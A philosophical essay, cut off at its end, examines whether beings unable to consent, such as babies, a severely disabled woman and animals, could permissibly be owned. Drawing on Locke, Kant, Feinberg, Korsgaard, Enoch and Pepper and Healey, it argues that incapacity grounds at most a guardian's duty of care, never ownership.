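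The same reasoning leads Frederick to reject slavery for life. Peter may be mistaken about himself, or may change, and a permanent contract would stop him from correcting the mistake. Frederick would let the law enforce only fixed-term contracts of up to about five years, which the slave could renew. The owner could not kill the slave, and the slave would give away all his property beforehand so that nobody bought a slave merely to rob him. Frederick's position is much closer to Mill's than to Nozick's, since he, like Mill, wants to protect Peter's ability to choose again. The arrangement may not even be full ownership. A reader's comment on Frederick's blog post objects that the mistress in his example cannot sell her slave, and the contract in his paper includes no power of sale either.

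So Frederick agrees with Mill, Sneddon and Ellerman that Peter's consent would not justify owning him for life, even though Peter asked for this. Only someone whose view is closer to Nozick's or Kershnar's can say that it would.

### Beings that cannot agree to anything

If Nozick is right, consent separates a permissible master from a criminal one, so its absence is decisive wherever an owner needs permission. A buyer who takes a baby does not have her consent, however well he treats her. This is the non-consent objection at its strongest, but it leaves open which beings an owner has to ask. Frederick says an owner has to ask persons, because each of them must discover for herself how to live. He says that an animal's best life depends on its biology, and that a cat cannot literally be a slave. His reason can be extended to a baby, who will one day have to make that discovery. It is hard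 to see how it applies to Elsa, who will never form a theory about what sort of life would suit her, and Frederick limits his discussion to normal adults.

If consent cannot justify slavery, then slavery has some fault besides the lack of consent. Similarly, a fight to the death is worse if one of the fighters is unwilling, but it may be wrong even if both volunteer. On this view, owning Elsa could be wrong even though she can neither give nor withhold consent. Whether it is wrong depends on what the other fault is, and the critics' objections to voluntary slavery don't clearly apply to her. Ellerman objects to treating responsible adults as if they were not responsible, and he thinks guardianship is appropriate for people who really lack the capacity for responsibility. Sneddon bases the right to self-rule on capacities that Elsa doesn't have, and says only that we should judge such cases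 one by one.

Locke's premise that God owns every human being would protect her better, because it applies regardless of what she can understand. But it would protect her only against an owner who claimed the power to kill her. To object to an owner who only wanted to sell her, an opponent of slavery needs a reason that depends on neither her consent nor her ability to govern herself.

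## Does incapacity to refuse leave a being open to use?

An owner may think that Elsa's incapacity helps him. She has never refused to belong to him, and she never will. If he concludes that her lack of consent is no obstacle, he could mean any of three things:

- Elsa has not objected, so she has consented.
- Elsa cannot consent, so nobody needs her consent.
- Elsa cannot decide, so somebody else decides for her, and that person has agreed.

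### Silence from someone who cannot object

Silence is sometimes a way of consenting. If the chair of a committee asks whether anyone minds finishing early and nobody speaks, the members have agreed, because each knew that she could object and that the chair would take silence as agreement. But if one member is asleep, the chair cannot infer consent from her silence. Elsa's owner cannot infer consent from Elsa's silence either, because Elsa does not know that there is a question.

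In *Interspecies Justice*, a working paper about animals, the philosophers Angie Pepper and Rich Healey treat consent as a normative power, an ability to change people's rights and duties by intending to change them. A woman who tells a visitor "Sure, go ahead" intentionally releases him from his duty to stay out of her house. To have this power, she must know that she has rights and can waive them, and she must intend to give somebody permission. A baby can do none of this. The incapacity that stops a baby from refusing also stops her from agreeing, so an owner cannot cite it as a sign that she agrees.

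Some philosophers set a lower standard for consent. Mark Rowlands, for example, suggests that a dog who responds eagerly to the offer of a walk has consented to it. Pepper and Healey reply that wanting something is different from permitting it. A patient who is afraid of dying may want an operation but refuse it for religious reasons, hoping that the doctor will overrule her. The doctor is still not allowed to operate. Similarly, a baby who smiles at the man who bought her may well like him, but she has not given him permission to keep her.

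A bargain is ordinarily void if one party can't understand it. Rousseau says in *Slavery* that a man who gives himself away for nothing must be out of his mind, and that "madness creates no right". If a man with advanced dementia signs away his house for a packet of biscuits, the buyer can't defend the deal by saying that the man didn't object. If an owner could count incapacity as agreement, people would be more bound by a bargain the less they understood it.

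A person who lacks capacity in law may still be able to consent in fact. According to 39 Essex Chambers (2026), the UK Supreme Court has held that people who lack the mental capacity to decide about their residence and care can still consent to arrangements that would otherwise deprive them of liberty. But an owner could not claim such consent from a slave who does not understand what an owner is.

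### Babies and unconscious patients

The claim that nobody needs Elsa's consent is harder to answer. Parents feed, wash and dress babies without their consent, and surgeons operate on people who arrive at the hospital unconscious. If lack of consent were enough to make treatment wrong, this care would be wrong too. Opponents of slavery therefore have to accept that when it is wrong to treat a being in some way without its consent, the missing consent is not the whole reason.

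But an owner needs to show much more than that some treatment without consent is permissible. For example, the fact that firefighters may break down a door without the householder's consent doesn't mean that burglars may.

He can easily fulfil a duty not to own Elsa unless she consents, by not owning her. He might argue that nobody can have a duty to obtain something unobtainable, but that would be a good argument against a duty to get her consent, which is a different duty. Similarly, if a dead painter's will forbids anyone to alter his murals without his permission, the decorators can comply by leaving the murals alone.

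The owner might instead say that he doesn't need Elsa's consent because she has no right for it to waive. Frederick points out on OUPblog that young children and adults with serious mental impairments do not have the full right to direct their own actions. That is plausible, since a toddler has no right to wander across a motorway. But one person's lack of a right doesn't automatically give that right to someone else. A man who is too drunk to drive has no right to drive himself home, but that doesn't entitle a stranger to take his car. Elsa's inability to direct her own life explains why her carers may sometimes overrule her, but not why anyone may use her for his own purposes.

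This suggests a way to repair the non-consent objection. Perhaps people may act without a being's consent for its own good, but not for someone else's benefit. This rule would allow the nappy change and the operation, and it seems to forbid slavery.

### Surgery, school, work and sale

Suppose a cyclist arrives at a hospital unconscious and bleeding internally, and a surgeon operates. She is paid for the operation, and a student who is watching learns something, so the repaired rule cannot forbid every treatment that benefits other people. It has to be about what justifies the treatment. The surgeon can justify the operation by the cyclist's good alone, but she could not justify removing one of his kidneys for the patient next door in that way. Surgeons also save babies, who have no settled opinions to guess at, so the justification need not depend on the common claim that the cyclist would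 have agreed if he could.

The cyclist's own good justifies operating on him only while he cannot decide for himself. Pepper and Healey note that when a competent patient refuses life-saving surgery, his surgeon may not overrule him for his own good. So when the cyclist wakes up, he may refuse another operation, however much he needs it.

Compulsory schooling is different because the child may object to it. Other people also gain from it, including her future employers. In the chapter *Of Paternal Power* in the *Second Treatise*, Locke says that parents should discipline children so as to make them "most useful to themselves and others". School passes the test because learning to read benefits a child enough to justify sending her even if nobody else gained. A government that taught children only to march and load rifles could not justify doing so by the benefit to the children alone.

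But parents do not have to do whatever is best for their child. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), the bioethicist Joseph Millum gives the example of Shamina, who takes an attractive job in another city although her son's new school has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. Millum thinks that above some threshold of well-being, she may balance her own interests against her son's. Most parents do this all the time, so a rule that every decision must be for the child's good is too strict.

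The rule can allow for Shamina if it distinguishes doing less for someone from using them. She isn't using her son to get the job, since she would want it just as much if she had no son. A father who sends his son to work in a factory so that he can spend the boy's wages, however, needs the boy to get the money. Shamina's son is entitled to decent care, and once he has it she may consider her own interests, but she still may not use him to advance her plans.

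Suppose the parents of a nine-year-old send him to iron shirts every morning for a stranger, who pays nothing. The stranger is pleasant and the work is not tiring. Some work by children is clearly acceptable, such as laying the table at home. Locke allows poor parents to make their children work, when they are able, for their own subsistence, and he allows a father to apprentice his son to someone else. But he says that a father has no power over the goods a child has earned by his own industry. On that view, the value of the boy's work belongs to the boy, and his parents may not give it to the stranger.

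The stranger could say that the boy is learning a trade. If the arrangement is for the boy's benefit, it will end when he has nothing left to learn about ironing. If the stranger keeps him because there are still shirts to iron, the boy's education no longer justifies it. The parents also cannot say that they are recovering what they spent on raising him. Kant argues in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that the cost of a child's upbringing is not a debt, and that parents can appeal only to their children's gratitude.

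The sale of a child to a kind owner is the hardest of these cases for the repaired rule, because the sale may do her good. Suppose a rich couple buy a baby girl from parents who can barely feed her, and give her good food, schooling and affection. These benefits may well justify moving her to their house. But the couple have also bought the power to sell her, lend her out and use her as security for a loan, and she gains nothing from those powers. She could have the same benefits if they adopted her, so the benefits do not justify owning her.

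The couple might answer that they would not have taken her unless they could own her. If her only alternative was to starve, it may have been right to let them have her. But once she is safe in their house, she needs them to own her only because they threaten to stop caring for her otherwise, and they could withdraw that threat at any time. A man who saves somebody from drowning may deserve thanks, but the rescue does not give him a right to own her.

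Affection does not cancel ownership either. In *Elements of the Philosophy of Right* (1821), Hegel says Roman law made children things that their father owned, even though he also loved them. Hegel calls this combination "totally unjust" and thinks the father's legal position must have weakened his love. He may be wrong about that, but even a father who adored his children kept an owner's powers over them, like Pettit's kindly master.

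### Research on children and donation between siblings

Some medical research is hard to reconcile with a ban on using people who cannot consent. To find the normal iron level in a four-year-old's blood, researchers need blood from healthy four-year-olds, who don't benefit from giving it. Many people think such research is acceptable if the parents agree and the risk is tiny, but it is wrong under a strict version of the repaired rule.

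Donation between siblings is an even harder case. Suppose Nina, who is five, is a match for her brother, who has leukaemia. Doctors would put her under anaesthetic and take some of her bone marrow, and she would be sore for several days. Her parents may say that this is good for Nina because otherwise she will lose her brother. That may be true, although parents desperate to save their son are likely to believe it on little evidence. It would not be true if the marrow were for a boy in another country whom Nina will never meet. Anyone who would still take it would not be doing so for her sake.

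Nina's uncle is an equally good match, but he refuses because he dislikes hospitals. The doctors may plead with him, but most people think they may not tie him down and take his marrow. If they may take marrow from Nina for a stranger but not from her uncle, the reason seems to be that he can refuse and she can't. That is hard to accept, because her incapacity is a reason for someone else to decide for her, but it doesn't entitle other people to demand more of her than of her uncle.

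This comparison lets us state the non-consent objection more precisely, as the claim that inability to refuse should not make a being available for uses that a competent adult could refuse. Applied strictly, though, this claim also rules out the blood test, since an adult may refuse to give even a drop of blood for research. Someone who wants to allow the test can reply that adults may refuse because they have authority over their own lives. A four-year-old doesn't yet have this authority, so she is protected instead by her interest in avoiding pain or injury, which a pinprick barely affects.

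That reply is reasonable, but if only her interests protect a child, other people may use her in any way that leaves those interests untouched. The same difficulty arose over selling Elsa to a household that suits her equally well. Still, permission to take one blood sample falls far short of ownership, just as a state that may make its citizens serve on a jury for a fortnight does not own them. The permission covers a single act with a limited purpose, and the parents can refuse on the child's behalf. An owner has a standing power to use the child for whatever he likes, and he is also the person who would have to refuse for her.

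### Authority that comes from a duty of care

The claim that the power to decide passes to another person is partly true, since somebody has to make decisions for a baby. Locke accepts it, writing of a child's father that "he that understands for him, must will for him too". But he was replying to Robert Filmer, who defended absolute monarchy by treating fathers as absolute rulers, and he reached the opposite conclusion.

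Locke argues that the parents' power comes from their duty to look after the child. The duty exists because children are born weak and ignorant, and Locke thinks God holds parents answerable for them. He compares parental authority to swaddling clothes, which support a baby and loosen as it grows. Several limits follow from this:

- The power ends when the child reaches the age of reason. After that, a father may no more dispose of his son's liberty than of any other man's.
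- It depends on care. A father who stops looking after his child loses it, and the foster-father of an abandoned child has as much of it as a natural father.
- The mother shares it, because the child has the same claim on her.
- It does not extend to the child's life.

Locke says that a father's authority over a minor is more properly a privilege of the child and a duty of the parent. Ownership differs in almost every respect. An owner who neglects a slave normally still owns her, and nobody becomes her owner just by feeding her.

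Parents can hand some of their authority to other people, such as a nurse or a schoolmaster. They can also hand it to an owner, but he would have only the authority they had, which was to look after the child. On Locke's principle that nobody can give away more power than he has, a sale cannot turn a duty of care into a right of ownership.

Rousseau reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument in *Slavery*. He says that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, because their liberty belongs to them. Before they are old enough to decide, their father may agree to conditions in their name for their preservation and well-being, but he may not give them away irrevocably and without conditions. For example, he may apprentice a daughter to a baker on terms that protect her, but not make her the baker's property. In the same book, Rousseau remarks that a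 father's love for his children rewards him for looking after them, so on this view parents benefit from their children through caring for them.

Kant argues that because parents bring a child into the world without her consent, they must raise her and, as far as they can, make her content with her condition. His reasoning suggests that when you act on someone without being able to ask her, you may owe her more than if she had agreed. A guest who accepts an invitation to a remote island has chosen to take some risks, but if you carried her there in her sleep, you would have to feed her and make sure she was all right. An owner who treats a being's inability to refuse as permission to use it is therefore drawing the wrong conclusion from that inability.

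Kant thinks parents possess their children in something like the way people possess things, because they may fetch a runaway child back from anyone who has taken her in. But he denies that she is their property, and he says they cannot transfer their right over her to anyone else. He thus separates the right to stop other people from taking a child from the right to dispose of her. Parents who demand their daughter back from a kidnapper need only the first right. Kant adds that even a slave's children are born free, and that the master must pay for their education because he has made their parent unable to provide it.

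People now often describe parents as trustees. *Special Agents*, a paper on parental authority, accepts this kind of model only up to a point. It observes that people usually enter such relationships to borrow an expert's abilities in one matter, whereas a child has to borrow far more from her parents. Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, asks who creates the trust, how the trustees are chosen, and who the beneficiaries are. With a trust fund, a grandmother may create the trust, appoint her lawyer as trustee and name her grandson as beneficiary, but nobody does this when a baby is born.

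These are good reasons not to take the comparison too literally, but Locke's argument does not depend on an imaginary grandmother. It assumes only that authority based on someone's need for care does not extend to purposes unrelated to that care. If a neighbour collapses and you take her keys to fetch her medicine, you may not use them to hold a party in her house, even though you have no agreement with her.

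### Feinberg's open future

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave this way of thinking its best-known modern form in his 1980 essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future". As Millum explains, Feinberg recognised rights that adults and children share, such as the right not to be assaulted, and rights that only autonomous adults have, such as the right to practise a religion. He thought children also have dependency rights to necessities like food and shelter, because they rely on adults for them. He called a further group rights-in-trust, which are the rights of an autonomous adult that other people must save for the child until she can use them.

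Someone can violate a child's right-in-trust years before she can exercise it. A two-month-old baby cannot walk, but a person who cuts off her legs violates her right to walk down the street when she is older. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) describes Feinberg's trustee as someone who protects these rights partly from the child herself, and presumably also from parents who would violate them.

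A baby enslaved for life loses nearly all the choices that Feinberg wanted to save for her, including where to live and what work to do. But suppose her owner instead promises to free her at eighteen, does so, and meanwhile sends her to an excellent school. She leaves with as many options as anyone else her age, so he has not obviously violated any right-in-trust. Yet for eighteen years he could have mortgaged her for his own benefit. The right to an open future therefore explains well why it is wrong to enslave a child permanently, but not why it is wrong to own her temporarily. Locke's account covers both cases, because he requires a guardian to use his power for the child's good for as long as he has it.

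Millum doubts that Feinberg has shown there is a distinct right to an open future at all. He reconstructs one of Feinberg's arguments roughly as follows:

1. Autonomous adults have a right to make certain choices for themselves.
2. A child who grows up to be autonomous will have this right.
3. So it will be wrong, without a very strong justification, for others to make those choices for her then.
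4. So it is wrong, without a very strong justification, for others to make them for her now.

Millum rejects the last step. He says that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and that a young child does not yet have any autonomy to respect. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, she has his permission, even if he refused yesterday and would refuse again tomorrow.

Millum also argues in *No right to an open future* that a right to as many options as possible would be absurd. In one of his examples, a religious sect admits only people who were baptised as infants, and a father declines to have his baby daughter baptised. He has closed an option to her for good, but it is hard to believe that he has violated her rights. Millum finds it more plausible that children should have a reasonable range of options, but then we need some other way to decide which options matter.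 He thinks the right to an open future adds nothing, because whatever is justified in claims about it rests on the child's interests or on other uncontroversial rights.

These criticisms hardly help a slaveholder. A girl who belongs to someone for life has no reasonable range of options on anybody's view, and Millum accepts that children have a claim to develop into people who can run their own lives. His arguments matter for a child whose owner raises her to enjoy service. Adults have no general right to keep other people from influencing their preferences, so Millum denies that parents violate a right-in-trust merely by shaping their child's preferences. They do wrong her if they brainwash her so thoroughly that she cannot think for herself. So if Marta's childhood left her fond of serving but able to reflect on it, the fondness alone would not show that anyone had violated her right to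 an open future, though her owner would violate it by keeping her when she grew up.

### Someone who will never be able to decide

Elsa has no rights-in-trust in Feinberg's sense, because nobody expects her to become autonomous. Millum's discussion of the baby's legs suggests that her owner still may not use her as he likes. Millum points out that cutting off the legs would be wrong even if nobody had ever expected the child to walk, because it would violate the child's existing right to bodily integrity. Elsa has that right too. She also relies on other people for food and shelter as much as any child does, so Feinberg's reason for giving children dependency rights applies equally to her.

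Locke discusses people like Elsa. He makes the harsh judgement that someone who never becomes able to reason is never capable of being a free man, but he does not infer that anyone may own such a person. Such people stay under the government of others, and he quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who says that their guardians are "to seek and procure their good". This fits Locke's general account. If a guardian's power comes from his duty to care for someone who needs it, a lifelong need makes that duty lifelong but does not make him her owner.

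Some of Locke's reasoning does not apply to Elsa. He says parental government prepares a child for freedom and brings it sooner, but nothing will prepare Elsa for freedom in his sense. Rousseau's argument is also less secure in her case. He says only children themselves may dispose of their liberty, and since Elsa will never be able to dispose of hers, nobody ever may. But this relies on his belief that children are born free, and Elsa's owner will deny that she has any liberty to dispose of.

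Kant has the same problem to the extent that he thinks parents owe their duties to a being endowed with freedom. Another reading of his argument fits Elsa better. Puls (2016), in *Kant's Justification of Parental Duties*, argues that Kant saw parents' duty to make their child happy as an attempt to compensate her, because they gave her the need for happiness by bringing her into existence. Elsa needs to be happy as much as anyone does. But this duty falls on her parents because they created her. It gives them a reason not to abandon her to a slave-dealer, but it doesn't explain what a stranger who buys her owes her.

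Things can go well or badly for Elsa, she likes some people and fears others, and she can show them this by how she behaves. These facts count against an owner who says he is no more her trustee than he would be the trustee of a stone he had picked up.

Pepper and Healey show how someone who makes decisions for another being should take such behaviour into account. In one example, Dan wants to vaccinate a stray cat, Hubert, against a deadly virus, and Hubert resists. Dan may catch him anyway, because Hubert cannot understand what the virus would do to him. But Hubert's resistance is still a reason against catching him, both because being caught will frighten him and because getting what he wants may be good for him in itself. Another cat, Sorensen, is terrified of the vet and needs an operation only for a minor complaint, so his owner may have to respect his wishes. Pepper and Healey leave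 open how their account of assent and dissent applies between human beings, but Elsa's guardian can hardly owe her less attention than Dan owes a stray cat.

This shows that Elsa's incapacity doesn't make her available to anyone who wants her. It less clearly rules out the harmless sale, in which her owner makes a profit and she is just as comfortable in her new home. In English law, a trustee who makes an unauthorised profit from his position must generally hand it over to the beneficiary, even if the beneficiary has lost nothing. If the same rule applied to Elsa's guardian, the price would belong to her, and his only reason to move her would be that the move was good for her.

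The usual reason for the rule is that trustees who could keep such profits would be tempted to neglect the people they serve. That is a strong reason to forbid guardians in general from selling the people in their care, but it doesn't show that the sale wronged Elsa if the temptation did no damage in her case.

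## Can anything stand in for the missing consent?

Elsa's owner might admit that she has not consented to belong to him but offer a substitute. He could say that she would have agreed if she could have understood the question, which is an appeal to hypothetical consent. He could also point out that she hugs him every morning and likes helping him fold the towels, which is an appeal to assent.

### What a being would agree to

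The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2011), in *Interacting with Animals*, defends a version of hypothetical consent. She starts from Kant's rule that nobody may use a person merely as a means. A passenger uses a taxi driver, for example, but this is acceptable, roughly speaking, because the driver consents. More strictly, Korsgaard thinks we must act in a way that makes it possible for the other person to consent. This rules out force, coercion and deception, because they leave the person no chance to agree or refuse. In her lecture *Fellow Creatures*, she gives slavery as an obvious example of treating a person as a tool.

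Kant applied his rule only to rational beings, but Korsgaard extends it to animals. When a person insists that nobody may make her suffer for their own purposes, she is defending her right to choose and also objecting to the suffering itself. Other animals share that second objection, so Korsgaard argues that the protection people claim for themselves covers animals too.

Animals cannot consent. Someone who catches a stray cat in a baited cage has tricked and trapped her, and the cat has no say in who takes her home from the shelter. Korsgaard proposes that we may treat animals in ways to which they would plausibly consent if they could. She means treatment that is "mutually beneficial and fair" and lets them live something reasonably like their own sort of life. She doesn't conclude that people should leave animals alone, partly because human decisions already determine the fate of most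 of them.

Korsgaard thinks that people who provide proper living conditions might be able to keep animals as companions, guards, rescue workers and aides to disabled people, and perhaps for wool, milk and eggs. She doesn't find it plausible that an animal would agree to be killed early for its meat or skin, or to be tortured in the name of science. Her test is looser than a rule that people may act on a being without its consent only for its own good. A guide dog is trained mainly to benefit a blind person, but Korsgaard can allow this if the dog also benefits.

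Whether an owner who keeps Elsa in comfort would pass this test depends on what alternative she is offered. She would accept almost any owner, even one who made her work twelve hours a day, if the alternative were starvation, but she would have no reason to choose an owner over a guardian who looked after her equally well. A would-be owner could therefore get the answer he wanted by choosing a bad enough alternative. Korsgaard can object that such a bargain is unfair, but then the unfairness rules it out, and it is unclear what the imagined agreement adds.

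### Dworkin's objection and Enoch's reply

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised a similar doubt about John Rawls, who argued for principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, David Enoch (2017) reports Dworkin's objection that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Like Pepper and Healey, Enoch treats consent as a power, and he explains that a power changes nothing until somebody uses it. It doesn't help a thirsty man that there would have been water if things had been different. Similarly, if Elsa's owner needs her permission, it doesn't help him that she would have given it.

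Enoch also sets out another objection, which is more of a threat to Korsgaard's test. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that an action is permissible because the person would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented for certain reasons, for example that it would save her life.
3. So the action is permissible because of those reasons.
4. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the action.

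Enoch grants everything except the last step, and draws a comparison with scientific explanation. A biologist may explain what a substance does in the body by its solubility in water, even though that solubility results from its physical structure. If several other structures would have had the same effect, solubility is the better explanation. Likewise, an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion might have agreed out of fear of death, blind trust in doctors, or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead whatever the reason, then what matters is that the patient would have agreed.

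This reply helps Korsgaard much less. We think a guide dog would agree to its job because the job seems good for it and fair, not because we have discovered that the dog would agree for reasons of its own. So the job is justified by those benefits and its fairness, rather than by the dog's hypothetical consent. Enoch suspects that tests based on what a rational person would accept have the same weakness, since they may already depend on the reasons for consent. Hypothetical consent could still be a useful check, much as some Christians ask what Jesus would do. A farmer who imagines his hens' answer may notice something he had overlooked, though this doesn't give him their permission.

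Enoch compares two unconscious patients to find out when hypothetical consent matters. Both need blood, and both would have refused it if awake. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in Enoch's example, forbids transfusions, and the other is a man who is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may give blood to the anxious man, but finds it at least more troubling to give it to the Christian Scientist. In his view, the difference is that she identifies with her refusal, while the anxious man may see his fear as something that gets in his way. The difference can't be that only one of them would consent if rational, because Enoch lets us suppose that reason would rid both of them of their objections.

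Enoch concludes that people value autonomy for at least two reasons. They want to be able to live in accordance with their deepest commitments (non-alienation), and they want the final say over certain matters (sovereignty). Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but how much salt he eats is still his decision. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy a concern for non-alienation, but it can't satisfy a concern for sovereignty. After someone has refused sex, it makes no difference that she would have agreed under other conditions. Similarly, a dictator who governs in line with all his subjects' deepest commitments still denies them sovereignty if he gives them no say.

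An owner is much like that dictator, so hypothetical consent cannot justify owning anyone who has a claim to run her own life. Marta's owner can ask her, so he has no excuse for guessing what she would say. If she refuses, it doesn't matter that she might have agreed with more information.

Elsa's owner will reply that she has no such claim, since she couldn't run her own life if he let her. He might add that Enoch doesn't think sovereignty matters in the same way for unconscious patients. But he would then need to show that being owned fits Elsa's deepest commitments, and she has no commitments about ownership. She loves her nurse and hates noisy rooms. We can use these preferences to decide a good deal about where she should live and who should look after her, but not whether anyone should own her.

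### Changing the being in order to ask it

We work out what an unconscious patient would say by imagining her awake, usually without changing her beliefs or wishes. To do the same for Elsa, we have to imagine that she understands property, sale and freedom, and a woman who understood these would probably want different things. She might find folding towels dull and want a job, a vote and a home of her own. She would very likely refuse to be owned, but her refusal would express desires that Elsa doesn't have.

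We could instead imagine that the woman understood more but still wanted only towels, music and her nurse. She might then accept the owner, but only because we had decided that understanding her situation would not change what she wanted. The answer depends on how we imagine her, and we can't tell from the real Elsa which way is right. Animals raise the same problem. Korsgaard requires that an animal live something like its own sort of life, which suggests that she wants to consult its present desires, since a cat who could weigh the terms of an adoption would no longer be much like a cat.

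Enoch discusses a related case, which the philosopher Sarah Moss suggested to him. An unconscious Christian Scientist would have lost his faith if he had been awake. He would then consent to treatment, but he would no longer have the commitment that the doctor was trying to respect. Enoch isn't sure what to say about this case, but for related reasons he suggests that we may sometimes need to ask what an ideal adviser would recommend for the patient as he actually is.

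This helps with people who care about being asked. Enoch mentions a colleague who would gladly lend you his book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. If you consider only whether he would consent, it seems that you may take the book. His adviser, who knows how he would feel about that, would tell you to ask him first.

It helps with Elsa too, because the adviser can understand ownership even though Elsa doesn't. She would ask for good food, quiet rooms, the nurse, and someone who had to put Elsa's interests first, but she wouldn't demand a vote for her. This is probably the best version of hypothetical consent for someone like Elsa, but it could give her owner at most a guardian's authority, because the adviser is only working out what is good for Elsa, which is a guardian's job.

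### Pepper and Healey on assent

Assent avoids the problem of imagining a different being, because it is something the actual being does. Pepper and Healey give it a central place in "Interspecies Justice", where they argue roughly as follows:

1. A being has a right to self-determination over some matter if it has a strong enough interest in controlling that matter and is competent to decide it.
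2. Many animals meet both conditions for some matters.
3. Animals cannot consent, because they cannot form and communicate intentions about rights and duties.
4. But they can assent and dissent. Assent can make it permissible to do something that would otherwise violate their right, and a competent animal's dissent makes it impermissible.

The right in the first step is a strong one. When a being has it, others must treat the being's will as decisive and may not overrule it for the being's own good.

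Pepper and Healey give two kinds of reason for thinking that animals have an interest in controlling their lives. An animal that does as it likes avoids frustration, and it often knows better than anyone else whether it is enjoying itself. They also hold that this control is good for animals in itself, though Cochrane denies this for most animals. People care about choosing when to cuddle, what to have for dinner and whether to go for a run, as well as about choosing their careers. Many animals make everyday choices like these, even though they can't plan a career.

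Someone can be competent to make one decision and not another. In medicine, patients are generally considered competent if they can understand the relevant information and communicate a choice that reflects their values. A dog deciding between the couch and a walk knows what each is like and can show which she prefers. She may not be able to examine her values, but some things are good or bad from her point of view, and she acts accordingly. Pepper and Healey think this is enough to make her competent to decide.

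The dog cannot consent to the walk because, like a baby, she has no concept of a right that she could waive, not because she lacks information.

Their main example is Esther, a 650-pound pig who lives in a house and spends her mornings digging in the garden, playing with her toys and lying in the sun. They think it plausible that people violate her rights if, without her assent, they pet her, groom her, or push and pull her to move her. If her human companions want to play but she sits firmly on her bed, they must wait until she changes her mind.

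A competent animal is even entitled to make a choice that is bad for it. When Dan invites the stray cat Hubert in from the snow, Hubert sometimes prefers to stay outside. Dan would be wrong to carry him in, even though Hubert could get frostbite or be hit by a car. Hubert couldn't understand the virus, but he understands life on the street well enough to decide. By the same approach, Elsa may well be competent to decide who hugs her and what she eats for lunch. Her owner would then have to respect her refusal on those matters, just as anyone else would.

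Willing behaviour counts as valid assent only if the being understands what it is accepting and has a genuine opportunity to refuse, without any threat of violence or deprivation. Pepper and Healey also want better evidence of assent when more is at stake. A dog's indifference may be enough to justify stroking it, but not putting it to work.

It is hard to say how much pressure makes assent invalid, and Pepper and Healey leave the question open. They say a dog may reluctantly assent to a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen, although this sounds rather like a threat of deprivation. Elsa's owner controls her food, warmth and company, so she might go along with what he wants even if he never threatened her.

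Dependence can make an apparently free choice hard to interpret. In *Can animals volunteer to participate in research?*, a researcher describes orangutans that people have prepared for life in the wild. One practitioner stressed that each orangutan chooses whether to become wild or stay with people, but others thought those who stayed had learned their dependence through training. The same page quotes Rijksen and Meijaard, who wrote in 1999 that rehabilitated orangutans who still depend on people are in "a peculiarly enslaved situation". If training has left an animal unable to feed itself in the forest, its decision to stay is weak evidence that it likes living with people.

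### Does agreeing to tasks mean agreeing to a status?

Suppose a husky has run eagerly to the harness every time she has pulled a sled. On Pepper and Healey's account, her assent may have made each run permissible. In Justice Everywhere, however, Pepper says that an animal's willingness to take part in particular activities within a role does not show that it consents to the role. By that reasoning, the husky's eagerness to run does not show that she consents to being a sled dog.

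One reason is that the husky doesn't understand the role, so she can't validly assent to it. Similarly, a horse that accepts its harness has no idea what a sale is.

But a lack of understanding can't be the whole explanation, because the same gap exists for Marta, who understands what an owner is. If she happily cooks dinner every day for ten years, each day's agreement leaves open whether she will cook the next day. An owner claims that her labour is his whether or not she agrees, and no number of agreements to cook dinner amounts to an agreement that he no longer needs to ask.

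A defender of ownership can reply that a role is only a name for the things that happen to someone in it. If the husky enjoys every run, meal and night's sleep, the defender may ask what she could still object to. The natural answer is that her owner has powers he hasn't used yet. Someone who counts only experiences won't accept this as a complaint on her behalf, and Pepper and Healey's account of assent doesn't show that this view is wrong.

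Suppose Esther's owner sells her to a neighbour but agrees to go on looking after her in the same house and garden. Nothing she can notice has changed, so she neither assents to the sale nor objects to it. Her contentment doesn't give the owner permission to sell her, but anyone who thinks the sale wrongs her needs an argument that doesn't depend on her objecting. Pepper offers one for working animals. She says that even when they are willing, people have usually used breeding, training and habit to turn the animals' powers to human purposes. *Is animal labour a viable route to interspecies justice* (2022), a discussion of a collection on animal work, similarly asks whether people may train animals for jobs at all, since animals can't consent to the training and it might compromise their agency. Pepper and Healey also argue, in *Pets, power, and legitimacy* (2025), that people's power over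 their pets is illegitimate.

Even so, an owner who took assent seriously and respected every competent refusal would still have the deed, but he would have to give up much of what makes ownership useful. If nobody may push or pull Esther against her will, an owner can't drag her to market simply because she belongs to him. He could force her into a trailer to go to the vet if she couldn't understand why she needed to go, but he would have to justify this by her good, not his profit.

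Medical research rules treat a refusal differently from an acceptance. Under US federal rules, researchers who want to enrol a child generally need her parents' permission as well as her own assent, if she is capable of giving it. Her refusal usually stands even if her parents give permission, unless the study offers an important benefit to her health that she can't get elsewhere. Similarly, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 in England and Wales bars researchers from doing anything to which an adult who cannot consent appears to object, unless they are trying to protect him from harm or reduce his pain or discomfort.

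There is good reason to treat refusal and agreement differently. A seven-year-old who pulls her arm away from a needle understands what she is refusing, and if the study offers her no benefit, she loses nothing when the researchers respect her refusal. If she holds out her arm, she may have no idea what the drug could do to her, so somebody else has to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Pepper and Healey note a further worry in medical ethics that a frightened or traumatised person may go along with something because she is afraid to resist.

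By the same reasoning, Elsa's owner should stop if she pushes him away, even though her hug doesn't entitle him to keep her. To put her to work, he would need both her assent and the permission of a guardian responsible for her good. The guardian could let her fold towels for an hour if she enjoyed it and it did her no harm. But the guardian couldn't let anyone own her, because a guardian doesn't have an owner's powers to give away.

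## How do courts and treaties treat consent and incapacity?

A prosecutor who charged Elsa's owner with enslaving her would have to address consent. The owner would have a good defence if the crime requires an unwilling victim, because Elsa has never objected to belonging to him. But her attitude may hardly matter if the crime depends only on what he did. Courts and legislatures have taken both approaches, usually in cases where the accused was much crueller than Elsa's owner.

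### Enslavement in the Kunarac case

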